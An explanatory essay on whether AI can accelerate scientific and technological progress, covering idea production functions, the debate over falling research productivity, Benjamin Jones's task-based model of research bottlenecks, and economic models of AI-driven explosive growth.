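# Whether AI Can Speed Up Technological Progress, and How Commercial Incentives Have Shaped Basic Science

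## What would a faster pace of technological progress mean?

Technological progress is growth in what people know how to make and do, such as a vaccine for a disease that had none, a wheat that yields more per acre, or a cheaper way to etch a chip. Most of it now comes from organized research. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's undersecretary for science, puts the cost of that research in the United States at about a trillion dollars a year in Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of the work, and people who build AI systems forecast that it will make discovery several times faster. To judge such a forecast, a reader needs to know how progress is measured and what pace is assumed to be normal.

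Statisticians classify research and development (R&D) by the researcher's purpose. Basic research seeks to understand something, without a particular product in view. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but to solve an existing practical problem. Development turns existing knowledge into a working product or process. The gene-editing tool CRISPR went through all three stages. According to Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, biologists had known of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes in general. Drug companies then needed years more to turn it into treatments. Because the categories depend on intention, the accuracy of official R&D figures depends on how accurately organizations report their own motives.

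Technological progress has no natural unit. The usual stand-in for an economy's level of technology is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labor and capital. If the same workers with the same machines produce 2 percent more than last year, TFP has risen by 2 percent. Economists calculate TFP growth as the growth in output that extra labor and capital don't explain, so it also reflects changes in regulation, competition or the weather. It leaves out most benefits that have no price, such as the extra years of life from a vaccine, and it includes the effect of a discovery only once someone uses it. Counts of patents, papers or new drugs measure the results of research more directly, but a trivial patent adds as much to the count as a great one. Research productivity is the rate of progress per unit of research effort, so it has the same faults as whichever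 measure of progress is used to calculate it.

### The idea production function

Economists link effort and progress with a formula called an idea production function. In its simple form it reads:

growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology and S is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for crowding. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress; below 1, it raises the pace by less, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) determines how much harder the next percentage gain becomes as technology advances. The constant α (alpha) covers everything else that makes researchers effective, such as their instruments, so a better research tool naturally enters the equation there.

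Suppose that λ is 1, and that 1,000 researchers produce growth of 2 percent a year when A stands at 1. At that pace A doubles about every 35 years. The number of researchers needed to keep growth at 2 percent then depends entirely on β:

| | A = 1 | A = 2 (after 35 years) | A = 4 (after 70 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| β = 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| β = 2.5 | 1,000 | about 5,700 | 32,000 |

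If β were 1 and the workforce stayed at 1,000, growth would continue but slow to 1 percent once A had doubled and to half a percent once A had doubled again. Growth stays steady only if S^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. In the long run, therefore, the growth rate of technology equals λ times the growth rate of research effort, divided by β.

Whether β is above zero was once an open question. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, trace the argument back to Paul Romer's 1990 model, in which β is zero and a larger research workforce means permanently faster growth. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a positive β to explain why the American research workforce had grown enormously while the growth rate had not changed.

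### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known measurement of research productivity, which it defines as progress divided by research effort. It mostly measures progress by a growth rate, such as that of TFP for the whole economy, transistor density for computer chips, or yield per acre for crops. It measures research effort by the "effective number of researchers", which is R&D spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers. Research productivity fell in nearly every case studied.

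Their main example is computer chips. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling took only about 14 percent more researchers than the one before. In the *Online Appendix* to the paper, Bloom and colleagues (2019) estimate that β is 0.2 for chips. For the whole economy, they estimate 2.5 or 2.6, depending on how they adjust for wages, so each doubling of technology takes roughly six times as much research effort as the one before.

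*The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the crop results from an earlier draft of the study. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew by around 1.5 percent a year, while the number of researchers rose by a factor of between 3 (wheat) and 25 (soybeans). The appendix contains one exception, cotton, where research productivity rose under one of the two ways of counting research.

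Progress in medicines has to be measured differently, since nobody can say by what percentage the stock of drugs improved. Bloom and colleagues counted new molecular entities, meaning approved drugs that are not variants of older ones. Between 1970 and 2014, research effort rose ninefold and research productivity fell by a factor of 5. Productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, so it partly recovered in the last years of the series. Bloom and colleagues concede that a count of drugs is a doubtful measure of ideas, because it ignores how important each drug is.

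Critics have challenged nearly every part of this argument. One, in a commentary published with the paper's abstract in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. The objection is persuasive for chips, where the number of transistors added per researcher has risen more than a hundred-thousandfold. But a different benchmark would change only how the trend is described. The next doubling would still require more researchers than the last one did, and growth forecasts are made in percentages.

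Another objection, from Alston and Pardey's *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* (2022), is that the measure divides a year's growth by the same year's number of researchers, even though research pays off over a long period afterwards, especially in agriculture. If research effort grows at a steady rate, a fixed delay alone changes the level of measured productivity but not its trend. Their point that knowledge wears out is harder to answer. When a pest adapts to a resistant crop, for example, some research goes into keeping yields where they are, and the simple formula doesn't account for it.

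The most serious challenge comes from Fort and colleagues, who doubt that growth in output is a fair measure of ideas. They matched patents to Census records for all US private employers and found that patents per inflation-adjusted R&D dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. Among stock-market-listed companies, which earlier studies relied on, the plain count per dollar fell, but the quality-weighted count rose. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its R&D spending by 10 percent could expect about 2.6 percent more patents; by 2016 it was 4.8 percent. Firms whose patents grew faster still had faster growth in sales per worker. The weakening was in the part of growth that patents do not explain. Possible causes include regulation, market structure and smaller spillovers, the benefits that firms get from research they did not pay for. Fort and colleagues add that a formula which needs a separate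 β for every sector and period does not describe a law of discovery very well. Estimates of β do vary widely, from 0.2 for chips to above 6 by one count of corn research.

Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents are only a subset of ideas, so they have not shown that ideas in general stayed easy to find. They also do not dispute that the country now spends far more on research for the same growth. The disagreement is over where in the process the loss occurs. AI that produces ideas would address the problem if ideas have become scarce, but it may not help much if ideas are plentiful and something at a later stage keeps them from raising output.

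### The forecasts

In October 2024 Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. That period would begin once there is what he calls powerful AI, meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He thought such AI might arrive as early as 2026. He limited his predicted speedup to about tenfold because of constraints such as the speed of experiments.

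At an industry meeting in February 2026, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, said that if AI could fit the next 25 years of science into five, the world would reach 2030 "with the technology and the science of 2050" (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5*). OpenAI had publicly stated this ambition in December 2025.

The US government is aiming for less than Weil's fivefold increase. In November 2025 it launched the Genesis Mission, which is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and instruments with AI. The mission's aim is to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade", according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). This would have to be achieved while research productivity is falling. In one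 version of Bloom and colleagues' calculations, it fell by 4.4 percent a year across the economy from 1930 to 2015. If that continued for a decade, productivity would fall by about a third, so doubling today's level would make research about three times as productive as it would otherwise have been.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the boldest claim, that AI will probably drive a century of progress across technology as a whole in less than a decade. The world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once AI systems do about as much cognitive work as humans, the combined total should rise sharply. The paper predicts a larger speed-up in mathematics and computer science than in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

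None of these forecasts includes a unit for measuring progress. "Twenty-five years of science" could mean 25 years' worth of papers, cures or economic growth. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank IFP, calls for Congress to require clarity about the mission's concrete goals.

Economic growth, at least, has a long record for comparison. US growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electricity, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the computer, as Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). The rate did vary within that period. Robert Gordon's figures for output per hour, which Arora and colleagues reproduce, show growth of 1.79 percent a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.82 percent from 1920 to 1970 and 1.62 percent from 1970 to 2014. Growth in the best half-century on record was thus about one percentage point higher than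 in the one before. In the same terms, Weil's forecast would mean 25 years of 2 percent growth in five years, or a little over 10 percent a year. This is only a rough comparison, since much science never shows up in growth figures.

### Three meanings of "faster"

A speed-up can be a one-off gain, a lasting rise in the growth rate, or a growth rate that keeps rising. The idea production function keeps them apart. The examples below use λ = 1 and β = 2.5, with technology growing at 2 percent a year because research effort grows at 5 percent. (TFP itself usually grows more slowly than that; 2 percent is a convenient round number.)

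Suppose first that AI doubles α once, making every researcher twice as effective overnight. Growth jumps to 4 percent. But because technology now advances faster, further gains become harder sooner, and growth falls to about 2.9 percent after ten years and 2.5 percent after twenty, on its way back to 2. Technology ends up permanently about 32 percent higher than it would have been. This is a one-off gain, though people living through it could easily mistake it for a new era. The Genesis Mission's aim, read literally, is a one-off gain of this kind.

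For growth to stay at 4 percent, research effort has to keep growing by 10 percent a year instead of 5. AI could make this happen if the number of machine researchers kept growing faster than the human research workforce does. A large but fixed number of them would not sustain 4 percent growth.

Explosive growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, requires a feedback loop in which better technology increases the research effort that produces further improvements. At β = 2.5, each doubling of technology would have to multiply research effort by more than 5.7. Below that threshold, the loop makes growth faster than it would otherwise be, but not explosive. Models of the whole economy include other limits on growth, chiefly tasks that machines cannot yet do.

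Economists call a technology that changes research itself an "invention of a method of invention". Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, a study from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, write that if AI is one, it would durably accelerate productivity growth. But a new method of invention can run into diminishing returns unless the method itself keeps improving. Zvi Griliches used nearly the same phrase in 1957 about hybrid corn, which gave breeders a repeatable way to produce better varieties for each locality. Corn yields kept rising for decades, but the productivity of corn research, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, fell by between 5 and 9 percent a year from 1969 to 2009.

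## How much can AI speed up a research field?

A better research tool raises α in the idea production function, but the formula can't be used to calculate the increase, which depends on which part of the research the tool improves. For example, software that proposes a thousand candidate drugs in an afternoon doesn't speed up clinical trials. AI can help by ranking candidates so that fewer need testing, by combining knowledge that no single person holds, and by taking over tasks from researchers. Ranking is the easiest of these to quantify.

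### Ranking candidates

Much research is a search among more possibilities than anyone could test. Choosing whether to include each of 30 ingredients gives more than a billion possible designs. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) puts the number of druglike molecules at around 10^60. Scientists have always used theory and intuition to decide what to try first. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) analyzes what changes when a prediction model improves that choice.

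In their account, which they call prioritized search, the prediction model gives every candidate a probability of success. The researcher tests the candidates from most to least likely, stopping at the first success or when the next candidate's probability, multiplied by the value of a success, is less than the cost of a test. If a success is worth 100 times as much as a test costs, the cutoff is a probability of 1 percent.

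Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 of 10,000 compounds work and a prediction model ranks 10 of those 20 in its top 200.

| | Without a prediction model | With the prediction model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next compound works | 0.2% | 5% in the top 200, then 0.1% |
| Tests needed per success | about 500 | about 20 in the top 200 |
| Worth testing at a 1% cutoff? | no | yes, as far as rank 200 |

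The model cuts the number of tests per success by a factor of 25, which justifies a search that would otherwise not have been worth starting. It still misses half of the working compounds, but that matters little to someone who needs only one.

Better prediction can lead to more testing or less. It may lift more candidates above the cutoff, so the researcher is willing to search longer, or it may rule out so many that fewer are worth testing. Agrawal and colleagues show that a search with a fixed maximum length becomes more likely to succeed and shorter on average if the better model raises the chance of having succeeded by each point in the list. They also treat a passed test as final, but a drug compound that binds to its target in a dish can still fail in patients.

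The gain from ranking also depends on test speed. When each test takes months, a laboratory has to test a large batch at once, and it pays for the whole batch even if the first compound would have been enough. With quick tests, it can test compounds one at a time, use each result to improve the next prediction, and stop when one succeeds. Better predictions and faster testing therefore each make the other more valuable. In 2023 the Canadian government made one of its largest research grants to "self-driving labs", in which an AI system chooses an experiment, a robot carries it out and the result updates the AI.

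Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, lists three requirements for a problem to suit this method: a space of possibilities too large to search exhaustively, a clear objective, and enough real or simulated data to train a model. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026; unrelated to the Google study of the same title) uses the term "Hassabis hypothesis" for the claim that many otherwise unsolvable problems meet all three. Finding a molecule that binds to a known protein often meets them, but deciding which disease mechanism to investigate usually does not, because the data are sparse and nobody can write down the objective in advance.

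Even where ranking works well, it speeds up only the search. If screening compounds takes one year of a ten-year drug project, making screening 25 times faster cuts that year to about two weeks. The other nine years of work remain, so the project finishes about 11 percent faster.

### Combining knowledge no single person holds

As knowledge accumulates, each researcher can master a smaller share of it. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University (not to be confused with Charles Jones), calls this the burden of knowledge in *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Albert Einstein wrote in 1932 that the individual investigator was inevitably "confined to a smaller and smaller section" of science. Researchers have responded by forming larger teams. Two brothers designed the first airplane, but designing and manufacturing a modern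 jet engine takes people from 30 PhD disciplines.

Narrow training also makes it harder for researchers to change direction. Jones and colleagues compared papers and patents by how far the researchers had moved from their earlier work. The further they had moved, the less impact the new work tended to have. This "pivot penalty" was larger in the 1990s than in the 1970s, and larger again in the 2010s.

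A language model trained on text from nearly every field has far more ideas and methods to combine than a specialist does. A biologist can ask it whether a method from statistics or materials science would fit a problem, without first spending years studying the other field. But the answer is difficult to check because, as Jones points out, errors are hardest to catch outside one's own expertise, which is where this kind of help is most valuable.

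This benefit is hard to quantify because, unlike the tests that a ranking saves, papers that nobody would otherwise have thought of can't be counted. A promising combination is also usually just the start of a project. Researchers still have to find out whether it works, which requires all the other work they do.

### A model of research tasks

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) treats a research project as a collection of tasks, such as choosing a question, writing code, running an experiment and interpreting the result. People can do any of these tasks, and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some of them. In this model, a laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a person would. The laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make the fastest progress it can.

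The rate of progress then follows from an idea production function with the tasks written into it:

rate of progress = ζ · Z^φ · [average of r^θ over all tasks]^(1/θ)

Z is whatever the research is meant to improve, such as survival after a heart attack or the efficiency of a solar cell. The constant ζ (zeta) is a scaling factor, and φ (phi) determines whether progress gets easier or harder as Z rises. The variable r is the amount of work done on each task. The exponent θ (theta) determines what kind of average the formula takes, and therefore how strong the bottlenecks are.

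If a project has two tasks, with outputs of 1 and 100, the formula gives the ordinary average, 50.5, at θ = 1. As θ approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean, 10. At θ = −1, it is the harmonic mean, just under 2. Raising the larger output from 100 to infinity would raise the harmonic mean only to 2. Economists would describe θ = −1 as an elasticity of substitution of one half, meaning that extra work on one task is a poor substitute for missing work on another. If θ were minus infinity, the result would depend only on the task with the lowest output.

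The effect of AI on a field depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how good they are at those tasks, and θ. For small improvements, a 1 percent rise in the productivity of machines raises the rate of progress by 1 percent times the machines' share of research spending. Pay accounts for about two thirds of R&D spending in official American and international figures, so Jones sets the machine share at one third. That is a high estimate, since much of the remaining third goes on buildings and materials. For large improvements, this rule overstates the gain, because machines' share of spending falls as they get better.

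### From 2.25 times to 225 times

If θ is −1 and research machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress becomes 2.25 times as fast. Consider a laboratory that had been spending $30 of a $90 budget on machines and $60 on people. If that budget is well divided, the machine tasks also account for a third of what holds the project back, so removing that third makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can then spend the $30 on people instead, which pays for 1.5 times as much human work. Multiplying the two effects gives 2.25.

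Most of this gain comes from the early improvements in the machines. By the same formula, progress is about 1.7 times as fast with machines that are 10 times as good and about twice as fast with machines that are 100 times as good, and further improvement adds little.

However, AI cannot make a telescope infinitely good. If AI performs only half of the machine tasks and the equipment that performs the rest stays as it is, infinitely good AI would make progress 1.44 times as fast.

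AI may also take over work that people do now. In Jones's example, machines start with half of all tasks. If they took over the other half without getting any better, progress would again be 2.25 times as fast. The gain from fully automating research would be modest because, with these starting values, today's machines are on average only four times as cost-effective as people at the tasks they perform.

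Very large gains require both changes together. When machines are infinitely good, the ceiling is

[ρ · (1 − s)]^((1−θ)/θ)

where s is the machines' initial share of spending and ρ (rho) is the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do. At θ = −1 the exponent is −2. The table gives the results for s = 1/3. The 50 percent row uses the same formula as the two cases that Jones works out.

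| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| none | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Jones defines "transformative" AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast, roughly as much as growth accelerated in the Industrial Revolution. As the table shows, this requires automating about half of human research tasks. With 50 percent automated, progress can be at most 9 times as fast, however good the machines are, and the limit reaches 10 at about 53 percent. Beyond that point, the machine productivity needed falls quickly as more tasks are automated, from about 100 times today's level at 60 percent to about 10 times at 80 percent.

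These ceilings assume that all equipment improves without limit. If half of machine spending goes to equipment that AI does not improve, then by the same arithmetic the ceiling at 90 percent automation falls from 225-fold to about 18-fold, and a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over about 78 percent of human tasks. A forecast for biology should probably start from these lower ceilings, because so much of the work happens at a laboratory bench.

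In pure mathematics or software design, nearly all of the work is thinking and computing, so very capable AI could speed up progress enormously. Software can also be tested on a computer. Oettl contrasts software with drugs, where AI can screen billions of molecules but trials still take ten years or more, and with chips, where AI has cut circuit layout from months to hours but engineers still have to choose an architecture and manufacture the chip.

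Applying the model to a field requires measuring how well AI can do that field's tasks. Jones's example is PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark that splits the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI system at the time scored 21 percent. This score is an ordinary average, which may overstate the AI's contribution because a few unfinished tasks can hold up a whole project, just as a rocket with 2 percent of its parts missing may not fly.

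### How strong are the bottlenecks?

Nearly all of these results depend on θ, so the next table repeats two of the calculations for other values of θ, with machines again starting at a third of spending.

| θ | Speed-up if machines become infinitely good at their present tasks | Share of human tasks to automate before a tenfold speed-up is possible |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.4 times | 30% |
| −1 | 2.25 times | 53% |
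| −2 | 1.8 times | 68% |
| minus infinity | 1.5 times | 85% |

The main estimate comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones. For each of hundreds of fields of science and technology, they examined how the impact of a paper or patent depends on its creators' individual records. A team's impact was consistently closer to its weaker members' records than an ordinary average of all the members' records would be. The estimated θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the typical one.

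This evidence is about people, but the model applies it to machines. Jones acknowledges the difference but thinks the same principles apply, which may not be true. A weak co-author's poor judgment can affect every part of a paper and spoil it, whereas a slow centrifuge only delays the work. A laboratory can also reorganize its work around a very good machine in ways that a team cannot around a very good colleague. The estimate is a reasonable starting point for θ, but it can't support very precise claims about AI.

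Amdahl's law, from computer science, gives the speed of a whole system as the harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts, weighted by each part's share of the work, so θ is −1. If a program spends 90 percent of its running time on one calculation, making that calculation instantaneous speeds up the program only tenfold. The ten-year drug project followed the same rule. But the law applies when every step has to be completed, and researchers sometimes find a way to skip one.

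Jones also argues from the history of computing in research. Inverting the matrix for one large regression would take an economist a lifetime by hand, and a computer does it in a minute. Regressions are central to economics, yet economists have not come to understand the economy thousands of times faster. Microscopes and telescopes improved on the human eye by similarly huge factors. Bronwyn Hall, an economist who wrote a commentary on the paper, makes the same point about particle physics, where computers transformed the central tasks but people still do a large share of the work. New instruments also create new human tasks, such as deciding what to do with the data. In the talk, Jones makes the comparison for the whole economy. Over five decades, the number of calculations a dollar buys rose by a factor of about 10^17, while total factor productivity roughly tripled.

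The history rules out a θ close to 1, because computers would then have sped up discovery enormously. It is weaker evidence for any particular negative value. If research problems were getting harder over the same decades, as Bloom and colleagues found, computers may have done a lot to keep progress from slowing down, even though the pace only looked steady. Jones also concedes that it is hard to say how to measure the rate of progress in economics.

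Other economists write the formula in a way that makes bottlenecks much milder. In their chapter, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl divide research into generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing, and multiply the productivity of the four stages together. They warn that a bottleneck at any stage can lower productivity. But under their formula, making one stage ten times as productive always makes the whole process ten times as productive, however poor the other stages are. This suits the screening of compounds, where doubling the hit rate doubles the successes per test. It suits a complete drug project less well, because a faster design stage doesn't shorten the trials.

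### Short-run gains and long-run gains

Jones's multiples all apply to the moment when AI improves, with the state of the field and the research budget held fixed. Later growth depends on φ, which is 1 minus the β in the simpler formula. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is above zero for both chips and productivity, so percentage growth in either would fall back after the initial jump.

Growth can fall quickly after the initial jump. If AI made every researcher in the earlier example ten times as productive, instead of twice, growth would jump from 2 to 20 percent a year, then drop to about 7 percent after five years and a little over 4 percent after ten. In the long run, technology would be about 2.5 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

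The assumption of a fixed budget may be too cautious. If AI makes each dollar of research more productive, companies and governments may spend more on it, and in the model doubling the budget doubles the initial rate of progress. Jones also assumes that R&D spending doesn't affect wages or equipment prices, because R&D is only about 3 percent of the economy. That assumption is less safe for a single field. If every drug company wanted to test ten times as many compounds next year, the price of laboratory time would surely rise.

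Jones thinks AI could matter without reaching the tenfold mark. If it raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, roughly the 1.44-fold case, living standards in 150 years would be 50 times today's. Growth would have to stay at the faster rate for the whole period, which would take more than a single burst of better AI.

### Can intelligence get around the bottlenecks?

Jones's paper opens with a passage from Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which proposes thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what becomes the limit once intelligence is plentiful. Jones and Amodei agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Amodei grants that greater intelligence can't eliminate the time that experiments on cells and animals take, and that scientists often have to run them in sequence because each builds on the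 last. He also grants that some fields lack data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose among them, and a superintelligent physicist might not do much better. He accepts that some systems are too chaotic to predict, that laws, clinical-trial rules and people's reluctance to change slow progress further, and that physical laws set absolute limits.

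In reply to the pessimists, he says he expects these other factors to limit intelligence severely at first, but expects intelligence to get around them over time, though never completely. For example, AI might develop a laboratory-dish experiment that replaces a study in live animals, or help build the instrument that collects the missing data. It might also improve how clinical trials are run, or improve the underlying science enough that fewer trials are necessary. He thinks AI will probably help build better AI too, but with a smaller effect than many people imagine, because the returns to intelligence also diminish in AI research.

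In the terms of Jones's model, Amodei predicts that ρ will keep falling as machines become able to do tasks that people can now do only at the bench, or as those tasks become unnecessary. Jones agrees that automating a wider range of tasks overcomes bottlenecks, and that this matters more than making AI extremely good at a few of them. If more than half of human research tasks cannot be done on a computer, he writes, even millions of artificial geniuses will not produce a tenfold speed-up at θ = −1. Amodei answers that AI should be thought of as a "virtual biologist" that performs all of a biologist's tasks, including experiments, either by controlling robots or by telling people what to do. If it used robots for everything, ρ would be close to zero. The ceiling would then be 36 even if AI left half of the equipment spending unaffected, so Amodei's tenfold forecast for biology would fit within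 the model. If the AI directs human technicians instead, their work still counts as a human task, so the ceiling is lower.

The model is more optimistic than Amodei in one respect, because in it money saved on one task can always buy faster progress on another. More money can shorten a queue of samples waiting for a technician, but not the time it takes to measure a mouse's lifespan. A project that requires ten six-month experiments in sequence takes five years whatever the budget. AI could shorten it only by choosing experiments well enough that fewer are needed, or by finding a quicker measurement that predicts the slow one. A blood test that reliably predicted a mouse's lifespan would speed up aging research more than any number of extra mice, but researchers would first have to check its predictions against how long mice actually lived.

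## Would faster research speed up the whole economy?

A discovery raises output only after companies have made and sold products based on it and customers have learned to use them, and people still do much of that work. Bottlenecks can therefore limit the whole economy, as they limit a research field. Several groups of economists have modeled this with closely related equations, but growth explodes within a few years in some of their simulations and not before the next century in others.

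### What past automation contributed

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat output as the joint result of many essential tasks, which they call "weak links." They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, which makes bottlenecks stronger than in Benjamin Jones's model of research, where it is 0.5.

A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the machine becomes slightly cheaper at a task, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The gain comes in later years, because machines keep getting better at the task, while people improve little. A college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix today than one was in 1950. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, in every sector they examined, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

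They then calculate what would have happened if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. Machines would have kept improving, but only at the tasks they already did, about a third of the total. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income, which was actually 42 percent at the end of the period, would have dropped to almost nothing. After that, even much better machines would hardly have raised output. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023, and at least 87 percent of that growth would have been lost.

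This figure rests on a measurement that the paper calls heroic. There is no historical record of which tasks machines did each year, so Jones and Tonetti had OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool built on a language model, list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far each was automated in each decade. By these estimates, machines did 81 percent of tasks in private business by 2023 and had taken over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate was half that, the advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the paper gives no figure for the lost growth in that case. With the original rate but an elasticity of 0.1, the loss is 57 percent.

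The estimate has also changed. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, put automation's share of past growth at around half. The 87 percent figure comes from a version dated March 29, which still warns that the numbers may change. It seems safe to conclude that automation mattered a great deal, but its exact share remains uncertain.

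### Infinite software

If past growth came from extending machines to more tasks, then making them extremely good at a few tasks should achieve much less. Jones and Tonetti illustrate this with software, which accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy. Suppose AI made it unlimited and free. The gain depends on software's share of the economy, s, and on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma):

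output afterwards ÷ output before = [1 / (1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

They make the same calculation for all the work people could do remotely on a computer, which they take to be a third of the economy.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

An elasticity of 0.3 would mean a decade of good growth, while 0.75 would transform the economy. At 1, the gain would be infinite. Nobody knows the right value for tasks that machines have never done well before.

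Benjamin Jones's model of a laboratory lets people and equipment move to other work once machines have taken over their tasks, but the formula doesn't. If everyone displaced from cognitive work could move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 78 percent instead of 19 percent. That is too optimistic, since few programmers could quickly become electricians. But much of the movement would probably happen over a few decades, so the 19 percent is better read as a short-run figure.

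### Two simulated futures

The software example holds the list of automated tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti's simulations let it grow through a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks and raise output. A fixed share of that output pays for research, which produces more ideas. Research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so automating production automates research too.

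In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of automation that US private business has followed since 1950. Growth rises only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, which means only that the equations stop describing a possible economy.

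Charles Jones presented revised figures in May 2026, in slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. In the slow future, income is about 15 percent above trend in 2060, up from 13 percent. In the fast one, growth now reaches 7.3 percent by 2030 and 13 percent by 2040.

The two futures differ less than they seem to. Jones and Tonetti calculate a number for the strength of the feedback loop, and growth explodes if that number exceeds 1. It is about 2 for the computer industry's pattern and 0.95 for private business, where a slightly stronger loop would also eventually produce an explosion. Even at 0.95, growth would in the very long run approach 19 percent a year, though weak links would make the approach extremely slow. For the next 75 years, it hardly matters whether machines will eventually be able to do every task or 3 percent of tasks will always need people.

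### The condition for explosive growth

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides research into sectors where progress in one speeds up progress in others. Better software helps researchers design chips, for instance, and better chips help them develop software. This technological feedback loop grows stronger as machines do more of the research. There is also an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

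For a single technology, this can be written in the notation of the idea production function. Let t be the percentage by which research effort rises when technology improves by 1 percent and automated researchers become more productive. Let e be the further percentage by which it rises because output, and with it the research budget, has grown. Growth then explodes if

λ · (t + e) > β

If β is 2.5 and λ is 1 for the whole economy, and t and e are both 1, the left side is 2, so growth speeds up without exploding. Software may be different. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, cites estimates that doubling research effort in software generally more than doubles efficiency. With λ at 1, that puts β below 1, so the technological loop would be enough to make growth explode without any extra money.

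In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of research tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Singularity here means infinite income, as in Jones and Tonetti's fast future. The simulation assumes the full automation of software research from the start, so it doesn't estimate how soon that automation will arrive, which is most of what forecasters disagree about.

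*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from the research organization Forethought, gives rough odds for several of these loops. It puts the chance that AI improving its own software could sustain accelerating progress without help from the other loops at about 50 percent. The odds are 65 percent for AI improving chip technology and 80 percent for AI expanding chip production. These are judgments, and they don't independently support the simulation, since Davidson helped write both works. The loop with the best odds is also the one that needs new factories, so it would presumably take longest to start.

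### Where the models part

Davidson and colleagues allow for bottlenecks and find that their result still holds if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. If machines keep taking over the tasks that limit progress (the "weak links"), no single task holds back output for long. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth can explode once machines have taken over the last weak links.

The main disagreement is about how fast machines will take over the remaining human tasks. At the historical rate of 1.7 percent of those tasks a year, automating half of them would take about 41 years. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2 percent, it would take about 17. An explosion within six years would require, at least in AI research itself, a rate far above that of any sector in Jones and Tonetti's data.

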